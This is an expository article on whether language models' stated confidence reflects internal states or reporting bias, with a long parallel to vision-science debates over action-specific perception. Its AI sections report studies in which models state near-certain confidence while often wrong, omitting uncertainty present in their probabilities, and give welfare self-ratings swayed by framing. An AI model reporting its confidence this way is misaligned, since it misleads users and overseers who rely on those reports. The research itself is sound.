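# Telling internal state from reporting bias in AI statements of confidence

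## What it means for stated confidence to reflect an internal state

Stated confidence is the confidence in an answer that a language model expresses, in words or numbers, when asked. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and then train further to answer questions. The model produces "90%" or "very likely" by the same process as the rest of its text. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether such a statement reflects anything inside the model that bears on the answer, or only a tendency to produce high numbers.

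Suppose two models each name Canberra as the capital of Australia and add "90% sure". Model A gives high numbers when its computation strongly favours one answer, and lower numbers when several answers are close. Model B adds "90% sure" to nearly everything. The two replies are identical, so a reader who sees only this answer cannot tell which model wrote it.

Some real models behave like Model B. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models that anyone can download 524 trivia questions and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidence numbers were 95 or higher. Two of the models never gave a number below 50 in more than 500 answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a similar pattern in a larger model.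 Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. All four models in that part of the experiment got fewer than half of those questions right.

### Evidence, policy and wording

A stated confidence depends on at least the evidence about the answer, the report policy and the wording of the question. The evidence is whatever in the model's computation bears on whether the answer is right. The report policy is the rule, learned or prompted, that turns an internal state into a number, a word or a choice. This can be written as r = f(s, q), where r is the stated number, s is the internal state that carries the evidence, f is the report policy and q is the wording. Model A's policy returns a higher number when s carries stronger evidence for the answer, while model B's policy returns 90 whatever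 s is.

As a working definition, a stated confidence number reflects an internal state if a different state would have produced a different number, with the reporting policy and the wording unchanged. If the number changes because the reporting policy changed while the state stayed the same, the change is a reporting bias.

Much of a model's policy comes from training. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites the view that confidence scores imitate how people write about confidence in the training text and do not reflect the model's uncertainty about its response. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later training on human feedback made GPT-4's probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy, possibly because the reward models that score answers during training tend to favour confident ones. These are the probabilities of the answers themselves, so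 training can alter the internal evidence as well as the policy.

The wording of a prompt can also affect stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) held a set of answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. The stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. These shifts were enough to reverse 4% to 9% of decisions for software that accepts an answer at 0.8 or above.

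Putting the confidence question in the wrong place can also change the model's answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a scale of ten labelled classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and showed each model the question and its own earlier answer before asking for a class. Cacioli put a similar ten-class scale in the instructions that precede a conversation. Five of the seven models then answered only 0.2% to 4.2% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 59% or more under the plain numeric request. Any change in confidence under that prompt would have been impossible to interpret, because the answers had changed too.

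### How a model produces an answer and a number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, so that token i has probability exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

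A model answering a multiple-choice question might give A a probability of 0.70, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05. If it answers A, its token-probability confidence is 0.70. If the user then asks how sure it is, the model generates its reply by the same process, and may output "90" because that is a likely continuation at that point. Nothing in the mechanism forces the 90 to agree with the 0.70. Any agreement comes from training, and an experiment has to establish it. The two often differ. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that studies consistently find token probabilities better than stated numbers at separating right answers from wrong ones.

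A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. At each token position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer uses that list and information from earlier positions to compute a result, which it adds back to the list. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the list into scores for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. Researchers usually use "internal state" to mean a pattern in the activations or something they infer from the output probabilities.

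Researchers read such patterns with probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to pick out one property from the activations. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built a probe for happy versus sad. They had a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under an instruction to adopt a happy character, and again under an instruction to adopt a sad one. They averaged the residual stream in each condition and took the difference, with some rescaling, to get a direction v. The probe score at any later moment is the dot product h · v, where h is the residual stream at that moment. A high score means that the activations lie towards the happy side.

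Steering uses the same direction to intervene. The researcher keeps the text the same and replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, then observes the output. This matters because a probe can find information that the model never uses when it writes its reply. If steering along v changes the reply as predicted, v has some influence on it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, steered Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, at the line break just after its answer. Steering along the high-confidence direction raised the confidence it then stated, and steering along the low-confidence direction lowered it. By the definition above, Gemma 3 behaves at least partly like model A.

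### Calibration and discrimination in ten answers

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

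Suppose model A answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 90% confidence for five answers, four of which are right, and 60% for the other five, two of which are right.

Calibration measures how closely confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level. Answers given with 90% confidence were correct 80% of the time, a gap of 0.10. Answers given with 60% confidence were correct 40% of the time, a gap of 0.20. Each level holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, where zero would mean perfect calibration.

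To measure discrimination, we pair every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs (four right answers at 90% against three wrong ones at 60%) and the lower confidence in 2. The other 10 are ties, which each count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Kumaran and colleagues measured similar values for Gemma 3, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12.

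The table adds three other ways of stating confidence in the same ten answers.

| Model | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% four times, 60% twice | 90% once, 60% three times | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| B | always 90% | always 90% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | always 60% | always 60% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| D | always 100% | always 99% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Model C has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user knows how good the answers are on average but not which ones to check. Model D, which follows an example from Servajean and Servajean (2026) in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, has terrible calibration, yet a user who noticed that 99% always meant "wrong" could find every mistake. Rescaling can therefore fix model D, but it can't improve the discrimination of B or C because, as Cacioli points out, no later adjustment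 recovers a difference that was never in the model's output.

### Accuracy and cause can come apart

Model C shows that a report can be accurate on average with no internal state behind it. High discrimination does not prove that a report reflects an internal state either. Imagine a model that gives low numbers to questions full of obscure names and high numbers to the rest. Obscure questions are harder, so its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But the rule depends only on the question. Someone who had never seen the model's computation could apply it, and the number would stay the same even if the evidence for that particular answer had been much weaker.

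This limits what a good score can prove. Meyer and colleagues found that the confidence two models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. These scores are high, but they come from 100 trivia questions on which one model made only nine errors and the other eight. They show that stated confidence was informative on those questions, but not whether the information came from the state of the model's computation or from surface features of the question.

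Stated confidence can also follow an internal state closely and still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question from the same model. In four of the nine errors, and in two of the eight, all three repeated the mistake. A model that faithfully reported such agreement would state high confidence in something false. The internal state may also concern something other than correctness. Kumaran found that stated confidence was a considerably better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or withhold it than of whether the answer was right.

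The right fix depends on whether the fault lies in the model's internal evidence or in how the model reports it. If the evidence is good but the reporting policy doesn't use it, a better prompt, further training or reading the activations directly may recover it. If the evidence is poor, better reporting only makes the poor estimate easier to see.

### Where people and software rely on the number

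Users of many widely deployed models cannot see the token probabilities, and Kumaran notes that stated confidence is then the only confidence measure available. Servajean and Servajean give the example of a system that flags possible abnormalities in medical scans for a radiologist. If it also reports which of its findings are unreliable, people can focus their checking on those. Other software uses stated confidence automatically to decide whether to accept an answer, withhold it or pass it to a human. With a threshold of 80%, none of model B's answers would be passed to a human.

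*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, where its main models got only 16% to 29% right, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.286 to 0.582 higher than that of token probabilities. In the worst failures, the model stated high confidence even though its output probabilities were spread over many options, so its report left out uncertainty that was present in those probabilities. These were weak models on a hard test. In three easier two-way tasks, Servajean and Servajean found that the confidence ratings of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 helped separate right answers from wrong ones, although none of the models used all the information available to it.

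Steyvers and Peters write that users rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty and may trust an answer too much when it contains none. They expect people without expertise in the subject to be especially susceptible.

Developers also ask models to rate states for which no answer key exists. For the welfare assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, another model interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, around 25 times for each of 41 opening questions. On potentially negative topics, the interviewer asked for a rating from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive). The mean was 4.41, slightly above neutral. Ratings differed by 0.69 on average between interviewers that led in a positive direction and those that led in a negative one. In 93.9% of responses, the model added that it may answer positively only because of its training, which would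 mean the answer reflects its report policy. That remark is also a report, so it too could reflect either an internal state or the report policy. Anthropic doubts that it arises from advanced self-awareness and suggests that the training data may contain discussions of the problem.

Nobody can compute calibration or AUROC for a rating of 4.41, because there is no right answer to compare it with. The rating can still be tested by rewording the question or by comparing it with the model's behaviour or internals. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that models' answers to a welfare questionnaire were generally not consistent across equivalent prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic compared self-ratings from the earlier Claude Mythos 5 with 57 probes for emotion concepts. The strongest correlations were about 0.3 to 0.4 in size, and picking the strongest of 57 tends to overstate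 the relationship. Such assessments have become routine, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the one that accompanied the next version in November.

### The parallel with human perception

Vision scientists have argued over a similar ambiguity for two decades. In action-specific effects, a person's judgment of size, distance, slant or speed varies with their ability to act, so someone carrying a heavy load may judge a hill to be steeper. The hill may look steeper to them, or they may only report it as steeper, much as a stated 90% may come from an internal state or from a report policy. Vision scientists have developed tests to separate the two, and some of these carry over to language models. The main limit of the parallel is that the dispute about the hill concerns an experience, how the hill looks to somebody, whereas the question about a model concerns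 activations and probabilities. We can ask whether a model's report tracks a state without assuming that the model has experiences. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, maintains that AI systems do not feel or experience anything, Anthropic calls itself deeply uncertain, and Martorell and Bianchi take no position. All of them could run the same steering experiment on the same model and agree about whether its stated confidence changed.

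## The dispute over whether ability to act changes what people see

The action-specific account of perception is the view that people see sizes, distances, slants and speeds partly in terms of what their bodies can do. The psychologist Dennis Proffitt developed it from experiments on hills in the 1990s, and his co-authors Jessica Witt and Sally Linkenauger extended it to tools, sport and virtual reality. Supporters think a hill looks steeper to someone who would struggle to climb it, while critics think only the person's report of the slant changes.

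The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can directly measure a percept, which is what a person sees before deciding how to describe it. Witt (2016), in *Action potential influences spatial perception*, accepts that researchers have to infer the percept from people's answers, and that the steps between seeing and answering can shift an answer even when the percept stays the same. The outcome matters for theories of the mind because some vision scientists treat vision as a module, a system that works without input from what a person knows, wants or plans to do. If wearing a backpack changed how a hill looked, that would count against this view.

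### The body as a ruler

The eyes register angles, but an angle alone doesn't determine an object's size or distance. A ball 10 cm across at one metre fills the same angle as a ball 20 cm across at two metres. Judging size or distance therefore requires some source of scale, and in one well-accepted case that source is the height of the person's own eyes. If their eyes are at height h above level ground and their gaze drops by an angle θ below the horizon to reach the foot of an object, the object is h / tan θ away. With eyes at 1.6 metres and a drop of 10°, that distance is about 9 metres.

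Proffitt and Linkenauger propose that the body provides the scale for spatial perception in general. Witt (2017), in *A Role for Control in an Action-Specific Effect on Perception*, explains how this would work. For objects within grasp, the ruler is the hand. An object that spans a small hand covers only half of a hand twice as wide, so it should look smaller to someone with the bigger hand. Linkenauger and colleagues reported this pattern in virtual reality, where people judged objects near their hand to be larger when the display shrank the hand. In sport, the ruler could be the spread of a player's attempts. An erratic golfer's attempts are widely spread, so the hole would look small by comparison.

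Witt points out that the proposal does not yet explain which ruler applies when, or how a hand can set the scale for an object far from it. Witt's own experiments explored a different mechanism, in which the brain forms a weighted combination of visual information and information about action. If so, taking control of the action away from participants should lower the weight on action and shrink the effect, and the effect did shrink.

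### Hills, softballs, tools and a ball on a screen

Mukul Bhalla and Proffitt (1999) had people judge the slant of hills with and without a backpack weighing about a fifth of their body weight. People wearing the backpack gave steeper estimates, as did people who were tired, unfit, elderly or in poor health. MacIntyre, Braithwaite and colleagues (2022), in *Does who I am and what I feel determine what I see*, calculated the size of the backpack effect from the original data and found a significant difference in spoken estimates for a hill of 5° but not for one of 31°.

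Witt and Proffitt (2005) showed softball players a board with circles of different sizes and asked them to pick the one that matched the ball. Players who were hitting well picked larger circles. Witt has since listed two weaknesses in this design. The players chose from memory, so their hitting may have affected how they remembered the ball rather than how they saw it. The result is also a correlation, so players who already saw the ball as bigger may have hit it more often.

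A later experiment by Witt and Dorsch (2009) addressed both points. People adjusted a miniature goal to match an American football goal in front of them, once before and once after ten kicks at it. Only the judgments made after the kicks were related to success. Because the goal was in view, memory can't explain the result, and the timing suggests that performance came first. The experiment doesn't show that the goal looked different, because someone who has just missed most of ten kicks might call the goal small for other reasons.

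The work on tools grew out of recordings by Iriki and colleagues, who found neurons in monkeys that fired when a raisin lay within reach. After a monkey had learned to reach with a tool, the same neurons also fired for raisins that only the tool could reach, but holding the tool without using it did not produce this change. Witt, Proffitt and Epstein (2005), in *Tool use affects perceived distance*, looked for a similar effect in people. Participants judged targets just beyond arm's length to be nearer when they reached for them with a tool, but not when they only held the tool. Witt and colleagues concluded that a person has to intend the action for it to affect perception.

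One of the tool experiments had only 16 participants, and another had only 8. In *Action Effects on Visual Perception of Distances*, Molto, Nalborczyk and colleagues (2020) pooled nine results from 250 people and estimated that using a tool moved the average distance judgment by 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% credible interval from 0.12 to 0.72. This measure, Hedges' g, includes a small correction for sample size.

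The most closely studied effect comes from a task based on the computer game Pong. A ball crosses a screen, and the participant moves a paddle with a joystick to block it. The paddle's size changes from trial to trial. After each attempt, the participant decides whether the ball's speed was more like a slow or a fast example from training.

Witt, Tenhundfeld and Tymoski (2017), in *Is There a Chastity Belt on Perception?*, ran this task with 16 students. The ball moved at one of six speeds between 26.2 and 67.5 cm per second. The students blocked 45% of balls with a paddle 1.86 cm tall and 92% with one of 9.28 cm. For each paddle, the researchers calculated the point of subjective equality, the speed at which a student would answer "fast" half the time. It was 41.43 cm per second with the small paddle and 45.07 with the large one, so students called balls fast at lower speeds when the paddle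 was small. The difference was 3.64 cm per second, a standardized effect of 0.50.

### What a cover story did to the backpack effect

People who are given a heavy backpack without explanation and then asked about the slope of a hill can easily guess the hypothesis. *Trapped in a tight spot* (Collier and Lawson, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment in which Frank Durgin and colleagues made the hypothesis harder to guess by telling some participants that the backpack held equipment for monitoring their ankle muscles. These participants carried the same sort of load, but their slant estimates were no different from those of people with no backpack.

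If the load itself had made the slope look steeper, a cover story about ankle muscles should have made no difference. Proffitt replied that the comparison was unfair because the experiment used a two-metre ramp instead of a hill, and so short a climb might take too little energy to affect perception. In 2012 Durgin and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real hill and got the same result. Proffitt has also warned that a cover story can introduce its own expectations. That is reasonable, but a story about ankle muscles gives people no obvious reason to lower their estimates of a slope.

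MacIntyre and colleagues found a similar contrast in two 2021 experiments on carried loads by Keric and Sebanz. The experiments were identical except that one included a cover story. In the experiment without it, every participant guessed the hypothesis and the load effect was 0.32 in the predicted direction, compared with 0.01 in the experiment with the cover story.

### Six ways to mistake a judgment for a percept

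In 2016, the vision scientists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued that the problem extended well beyond the backpack studies. They reviewed claims that thought, desire, emotion or ability to act changes what people see, and described six pitfalls that they believed could explain nearly all of them. The table gives an example of each pitfall from research on action.

| Pitfall | Example |
|---|---|
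| Testing only predictions that an effect will appear | An experimenter tests people who intend to reach through a gap, but never people who don't, for whom the account predicts no effect. |
| Confusing perception with judgment | A tired walker reports how steep a hill feels and not how steep it looks. |
| Demand and response bias | Someone given a heavy backpack works out that the hill is supposed to seem steeper. |
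| Low-level visual differences | A block looks smaller beside a magnified hand because of the contrast in size. |
| Attention | A player with a large paddle watches the ball more closely, and a ball looks slower when the eyes follow it. |
| Memory | A softball player picks out the size of the ball after it has gone from view. |

Witt notes that the burden of proof is uneven, because critics can discredit an effect by showing that it falls into one pitfall, while defenders have to rule out all six. But the general claim that ability to act can change perception needs only one effect that survives all six. The dispute has therefore come to centre on Pong, which Witt offers as an effect that avoids every pitfall, so showing that the backpack effect comes from the response doesn't settle the matter.

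### Effects in the wrong places

Collier and Lawson addressed the first pitfall. If action-specific effects require an intention to act, they should disappear when the intention is missing. The researchers gave 36 people gloves with extra padding on one hand, which increased the narrowest gap that hand could pass through from 9.8 to 10.4 cm. Participants then matched the width of various gaps by moving two lines on a laptop screen. Half had to consider before each match whether their hand would fit, while the other half only matched the width.

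People judged gaps to be slightly narrower when using the padded hand, with estimates averaging 68% of the true width for that hand and 69% for the other. If the action-specific account were right, only the group that considered reaching through should have shown this difference, but it did not vary detectably between the groups. Collier and Lawson suspected that naming a hand on every trial, with no explanation, had led participants to expect the hands to matter.

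Their second experiment gave 36 new participants a cover story to explain the position of their hands and told all of them to imagine reaching through the gap. This time the account predicted an effect, but the researchers found none. This is suggestive, but other things changed besides the cover story. Participants told the experimenter how to move the lines, the laptop stood at a right angle to the gap, and the gloves had different padding. The first effect was also so small that it could easily have failed to appear in a second group of 36.

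Collier and Lawson (2018) discussed another failed replication in *Getting a grasp on action-specific scaling*, a separate reply to Witt. Linkenauger, Witt and Proffitt had reported that right-handers judge an object to be smaller when they intend to pick it up with their right hand, which they believe can grasp larger things. Collier and Lawson repeated the test with blocks of several sizes and found no clear difference between the hands, whether or not people thought they could grasp the blocks.

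The pooled data also cast doubt on the role of intention. Molto and colleagues compared distance experiments that told people to perform an action with experiments that didn't. The effects differed by only 0.07, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.36. Proffitt and Linkenauger suggest that viewing a distance automatically prepares a relevant action, so people may form an intention without being told to act. That would explain why the effects differed so little, but it would also make the account harder to test, because an effect in a group without instructions would no longer count against it.

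### Compliance and sincere misjudgment

A participant's answer can change while what they see stays the same, for at least two reasons. One is deliberate compliance, where the participant guesses what the experimenter hopes to find and adjusts the answer to fit. The other is honest inference. A player who has just missed a ball may take the miss as a sign that the ball was fast and report a fast ball, although it looked no faster than the last one. Witt, Tenhundfeld and Tymoski make the same distinction between response bias and what they call judgment-based processing.

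Several of the best-known replies to the critics address whether participants gave the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. Evidence that they didn't does not rule out that they sincerely misjudged what they saw. Likewise, a language model that gives nearly every answer 90% confidence may not be adjusting the number to suit the user.

Witt and Sugovic made one of these replies in 2013, with a study of 35 people playing Pong. They compared compliant participants with non-compliant ones, because if the effect came from people trying to help the experimenter, it should depend on how compliant they are. They concluded that response bias could not explain the effect.

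Critics had recommended a more direct check, asking people after the experiment what they thought it was about. If only those who guessed the hypothesis show the effect, it probably comes from compliance. Witt, Tenhundfeld and Tymoski gave such a survey to their 16 Pong players. Its eight questions became steadily more specific, from an open one about the study's purpose to one that stated the hypothesis and asked whether the player had suspected it. The experiment also varied the background colour to draw attention away from the paddle.

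Twelve of the 16 did not mention paddle size when asked about the experiment's purpose. Their answers still shifted by 3.73 cm per second between paddles, a standardized effect of 0.56. Among the eight who also did not mention it when asked which factors might affect the ball's apparent speed, the shift was 3.23 cm per second, an effect of 0.40. Eight people alone provide only modest evidence. But the effect was close to its full size in people who showed no sign of knowing what the experimenters wanted, which is hard to explain by compliance.

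In a second experiment, the researchers told 17 new players about the effect and instructed them to report how fast the ball appeared without letting paddle size or other irrelevant factors influence them. Their answers still shifted by 2.87 cm per second, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. However, the warning did eliminate the effect of background color found in the first experiment, where players had called the ball faster against red than against blue.

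The researchers compare the result to a visual illusion, which persists even when people know about it. This is a fair argument against deliberate exaggeration, which players could have stopped, but it is weaker against sincere misjudgment. A player who doesn't notice that a miss has influenced an answer can't easily remove that influence, and would also pass the survey as someone who never guessed the hypothesis. People can discount some influences when told to, as they did with the background colour, but the difficulty of a catch may be much harder to set aside.

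### Pooled effects and the question they leave open

Molto and colleagues tried to test the compliance explanation with a meta-analysis of 37 studies of distance judgments, covering 1,035 participants. Removing one extreme result lowered the overall effect from 0.46 to 0.29, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.47. For loads such as backpacks, the effect was only 0.13, and the data favoured no effect by about six to one. The researchers advise even supporters of the view that ability to act changes what people see not to rely on experiments with weights.

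Molto and colleagues reasoned that compliance should produce larger effects when the same person goes through both conditions, because the purpose is then easier to guess. They also expected larger effects in spoken estimates than in other measures, because people can adjust a spoken number at will. They found neither pattern, although the data were about equally likely whether or not the two designs differed. They also estimated that the average experiment had only a 37% chance of detecting the effect under study. They wrote that their results did not support the compliance explanation but did not rule it out.

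MacIntyre and colleagues thought that even this comparison was premature, because differences in experiment quality could hide the pattern. Their own review, two years later, included 68 experiments with 3,195 participants and rated the quality of each experiment. It covered hills and stairs as well as distances, and bodily states such as age, pain and fatigue as well as loads. Because the experiments varied so much, the reviewers calculated separate averages for each state and type of measurement rather than one for the whole field.

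The pooled results were mixed:

- Older people judged distances to be longer than younger people did. The difference was 0.75 standard deviations at 4 metres and 1.48 at 12 metres.
- People with a heavy load gave longer spoken estimates of distance, but the load made no difference when they walked blindfold to where they thought the target was.
- Exhausting exercise raised spoken estimates of how steep a hill was. In the two distance experiments that the reviewers could combine, exercise had no effect.
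- People who had drunk sugar judged shallow hills to be less steep than people who had drunk a sweetened placebo. For steeper hills there was no reliable difference.
- Padded gloves had no effect on the judged width of gaps, and neither did self-rated fitness on the judged slant of hills.

All 68 experiments had a high risk of bias. None was preregistered, meaning no team had publicly fixed its hypothesis and analysis in advance. Only 14 kept participants unaware of the hypothesis and checked afterwards that this had worked. MacIntyre and colleagues concluded that it remains uncertain whether any bodily state affects spatial perception.

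They put most trust in the sugar experiments, because a placebo keeps people from knowing which group they are in. This protects well against compliance but less well against sincere misjudgment, since a person with more energy might find the thought of a climb less daunting and therefore call the hill less steep. The large age differences are harder still to interpret, because experimenters cannot randomly assign age and older participants have had more practice at judging distances. For moderate hills of 9° or 10°, the older groups gave lower estimates than the younger ones, the opposite of what the account predicts.

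### The Pong effect in 2026

The newest evidence makes it very unlikely that the Pong effect is a statistical accident. In *The paddle effect on speed perception*, Luo, Zhang and Yamada (2026) pooled 26 studies with 542 participants and estimated the effect at 0.80, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.88. Leaving out any one article changed the estimate by no more than 0.02, and the researchers found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. The effect was about as large when studies measured how people acted on the ball as when they asked people to classify its speed, although only six results came from measures of action. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that experimental demands do not explain the effect.

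Twelve of the 13 articles in their analysis came from Witt or people working with Witt. Laboratories that use similar methods can get very consistent results even if they all make the same mistake. The other article, published by Wladimir Kirsch and Wilfried Kunde in 2018, replicated the effect with 12 people but challenged its explanation. In their experiments, paddle size still affected judgments of speed when people only watched a computer-controlled paddle. These people weren't trying to catch anything, so their own ability could hardly be the cause.

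Witt's earlier experiments had supported the action-specific account. When the ball moved in a straight line, paddle size made little difference to how many balls people blocked or how fast they judged the ball to be. This fits the action-specific account, but it also fits sincere misjudgment, because an easy catch gives a player no reason to think the ball was fast. The experiments with spectators provided stronger evidence. People judged the ball to be faster with a small paddle when they watched another person play, but not when they watched a computer, even one that missed more often with the small paddle. If people inferred speed from misses, the computer's misses should have affected their judgments too.

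The conflict over computer-controlled paddles is therefore central to the dispute. The new meta-analysis can't resolve it because Luo and colleagues excluded experiments in which people watched someone or something else play. If Kirsch and Kunde are right, the paddle might still change how fast the ball looks, but for a visual reason unrelated to the player's ability. Ability does matter if Witt is right, but people might still be judging the ball's speed by how hard their own catch felt.

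The evidence for the backpack effect is weaker than the evidence for the Pong effect. The backpack effect has failed to appear when people had another reason for carrying the load, and Witt, who defends the Pong effect as perceptual, describes the backpack question as unresolved. Deliberate compliance is now an unlikely explanation for the Pong effect, but researchers still disagree about whether the small paddle changes how fast the ball looks or only how fast people sincerely judge it to be.

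## How vision scientists tried to separate perception from judgment

To tell a change in what people see from a change in what they report, researchers need a situation in which the two would produce different answers. Vision scientists have devised several, and in each they have to account for people who deliberately give the answer they think is expected and people who sincerely misjudge what they saw.

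### Asking about a different property

Loomis and Philbeck (2008) argued in *Measuring spatial perception with spatial updating and action* that claims that intention or effort changes perceived distance depend on what distance perception means and how researchers measure it. One remedy they recommended was the indirect measure, in which researchers ask about one property and use the answer to infer another.

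Size can serve as an indirect measure of distance. An object's size is 2d tan(θ/2), where d is its distance and θ is the angle it fills at the eye. Holding a tool doesn't change θ, so a target that looks 10% nearer should also look 10% smaller. In *Tool Use Affects Spatial Perception*, Witt describes experiments by Suh and Abrams in which participants judged targets beyond arm's length to be smaller when they reached for them with a tool. Only two of the 96 participants guessed that the experiment was about distance and that the tool should make the target seem closer.

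Witt had used shape in the same way in 2011. Three circles on a table formed a triangle, with the two base circles within reach and the apex circle out of reach. If reaching with a tool makes the apex look closer, the triangle should look shorter. Suppose the base is 50 cm away and the apex 80 cm away, so the triangle is 30 cm tall. If the apex looked 5% nearer and the base looked no nearer, the triangle would look 26 cm tall, or 13% shorter.

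In the first experiment, participants adjusted a triangle on a monitor until it had the same proportions as the one on the table. In the second, they moved the base circles until the triangle on the table looked equilateral. After each judgment they reached for the far circle, using a conductor's baton in one block of trials and only their hand in the other. In both experiments, their settings implied a triangle that was shorter relative to its base when they were using the baton.

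Compliance is an unlikely explanation, because a participant who wanted to help would have had to guess that the baton was supposed to make the circle look closer and then work out how that would affect the triangle. Sincere misjudgment is harder to rule out. Someone who can touch the far circle with a baton may come to think of it as close and use that belief when judging the triangle.

The researcher also has to know which way the indirect measure should move. In the chapter, Witt writes that tools that extend people's abilities make targets look closer and bigger, yet treats smaller size judgments as evidence that targets looked closer. Both effects could exist, but they would change size judgments in opposite directions. Unless researchers predict one direction in advance, they could count either result as support.

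### Measuring what people do

The other remedy was to measure actions. In blind walking, a person looks at a target, closes their eyes and walks to where they think it is. Researchers can also ask people to throw something to a target, or film them reaching for it and grasping it. The instructions mention only the goal of the action, so participants get fewer hints about how the target is supposed to look.

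What people say about distance often disagrees with how they act, even when they aren't carrying a load or holding a tool. Spoken estimates are typically about 65% to 75% of the true distance, while blind walking in the same places can be nearly accurate. One of the two measures must therefore be a poor guide to how far away the target looks, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

A person could also walk the right distance by estimating the number of steps in advance and counting them. Fukusima, Loomis and Da Silva (1997), in *Visual Perception of Egocentric Distance as Assessed by Triangulation*, examined a method that makes counting less useful. The observer looks at a target, closes their eyes and keeps pointing at it while walking a path that passes by it. The change in pointing direction shows where they take the target to be. In a simplified case, someone who steps 3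 metres sideways and swings their arm through 31° is treating the target as 3 / tan 31°, or about 5 metres, from the starting point.

Players in another game from Witt's laboratory released a net that rose to meet a fish crossing the screen. The net was 1.7, 5.6 or 11.5 cm tall. If the fish looked slower with a bigger net, players should have waited longer before releasing the net. At the fish's two slowest speeds, the 12 players waited 1,139 milliseconds on average with the biggest net and 1,039 with the smallest. They also rated the fish as slower when they had a bigger net.

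The players' actions agreed with their ratings, which is good evidence against a habit that affects only the ratings. But a bigger net also gave players more time to act. The net rose at 19 cm per second, so the biggest one would still have touched the fish if the player released it about 0.35 seconds late, compared with about 0.09 seconds for the smallest. The researchers found that players usually caught slow fish near the middle of the net, which suggests that they weren't aiming to catch them with its top edge. Even so, players with a bigger net may watch the fish for longer, however fast it looks, because they can release the net later and still catch it.

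Actions also have their own calibration. When people walk with their eyes open, they learn how the rate and length of their steps relate to the motion they see, and they rely on that relation when they can't see. The distance they then walk is w = g × p, where p is the perceived distance and g is the calibration of the walk. A backpack could make a target look 10% farther away and also make each step about 9% shorter than the walker assumes. These changes would cancel, so the walker would stop in the same place as someone without a backpack.

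This complicates MacIntyre and colleagues' finding that heavy loads raised spoken estimates of distance but not the distance people walked blindfolded. The simplest reading is that the load changed only what people said, but the walking results alone can't rule out that it also changed perception and that a change in how people walked hid the effect.

*Simple action alters attention towards visual features* describes the vision that supports action as at least somewhat separate from the vision that supports other kinds of perception and thought. If so, an accurate reach doesn't prove that the target looked to be in the right place. Conscious reasoning can also affect actions, since a person can decide that a target must be far away and then walk farther.

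### Applying the same influence to the measure

Stretched vision cannot explain the strangely long bodies in El Greco's paintings, though some people have suggested it. The painter's canvas would have looked stretched to him too, so he would have had to paint a figure with normal proportions to make it match the model.

Firestone and Scholl based a test on this reasoning in *“Top-Down” Effects Where None Should Be Found* (2014). Earlier researchers had claimed that holding a rod across the body makes a doorway look narrower. Firestone and Scholl asked participants to adjust one opening to match the width of another, and to imagine walking through both. If the rod made openings look narrower, it should have affected both equally and left the match unchanged. Participants with the rod still set the adjustable opening narrower than participants without it, so the difference must have come from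 something other than a uniform change in how openings look.

Suppose an influence multiplies the apparent size of a target by a and the apparent size of a reference by b. People answer by adjusting the reference until the two look equal. If the target's size is T and the reference's final size is R, then bR = aT, so R = (a/b)T. When a and b are equal, the influence has no effect on the answer.

Kirsch, Ullrich and Kunde, in *Are Effects of Action on Perception Real?*, objected that a and b need not be the same. In another of Firestone and Scholl's experiments, participants wrote about something ethical or unethical they had done and then chose a grey patch to match the brightness of the room. Those who wrote about an unethical act chose darker patches. Firestone and Scholl reasoned that a perceptual effect should have made the patches look darker too, leaving the match unchanged. Kirsch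 and colleagues replied that people might link their mood to the room they were sitting in but not to patches that appeared later. They suggested having people write on the grey patches and then use similar patches to judge another room. If the effect were perceptual, it should then reverse.

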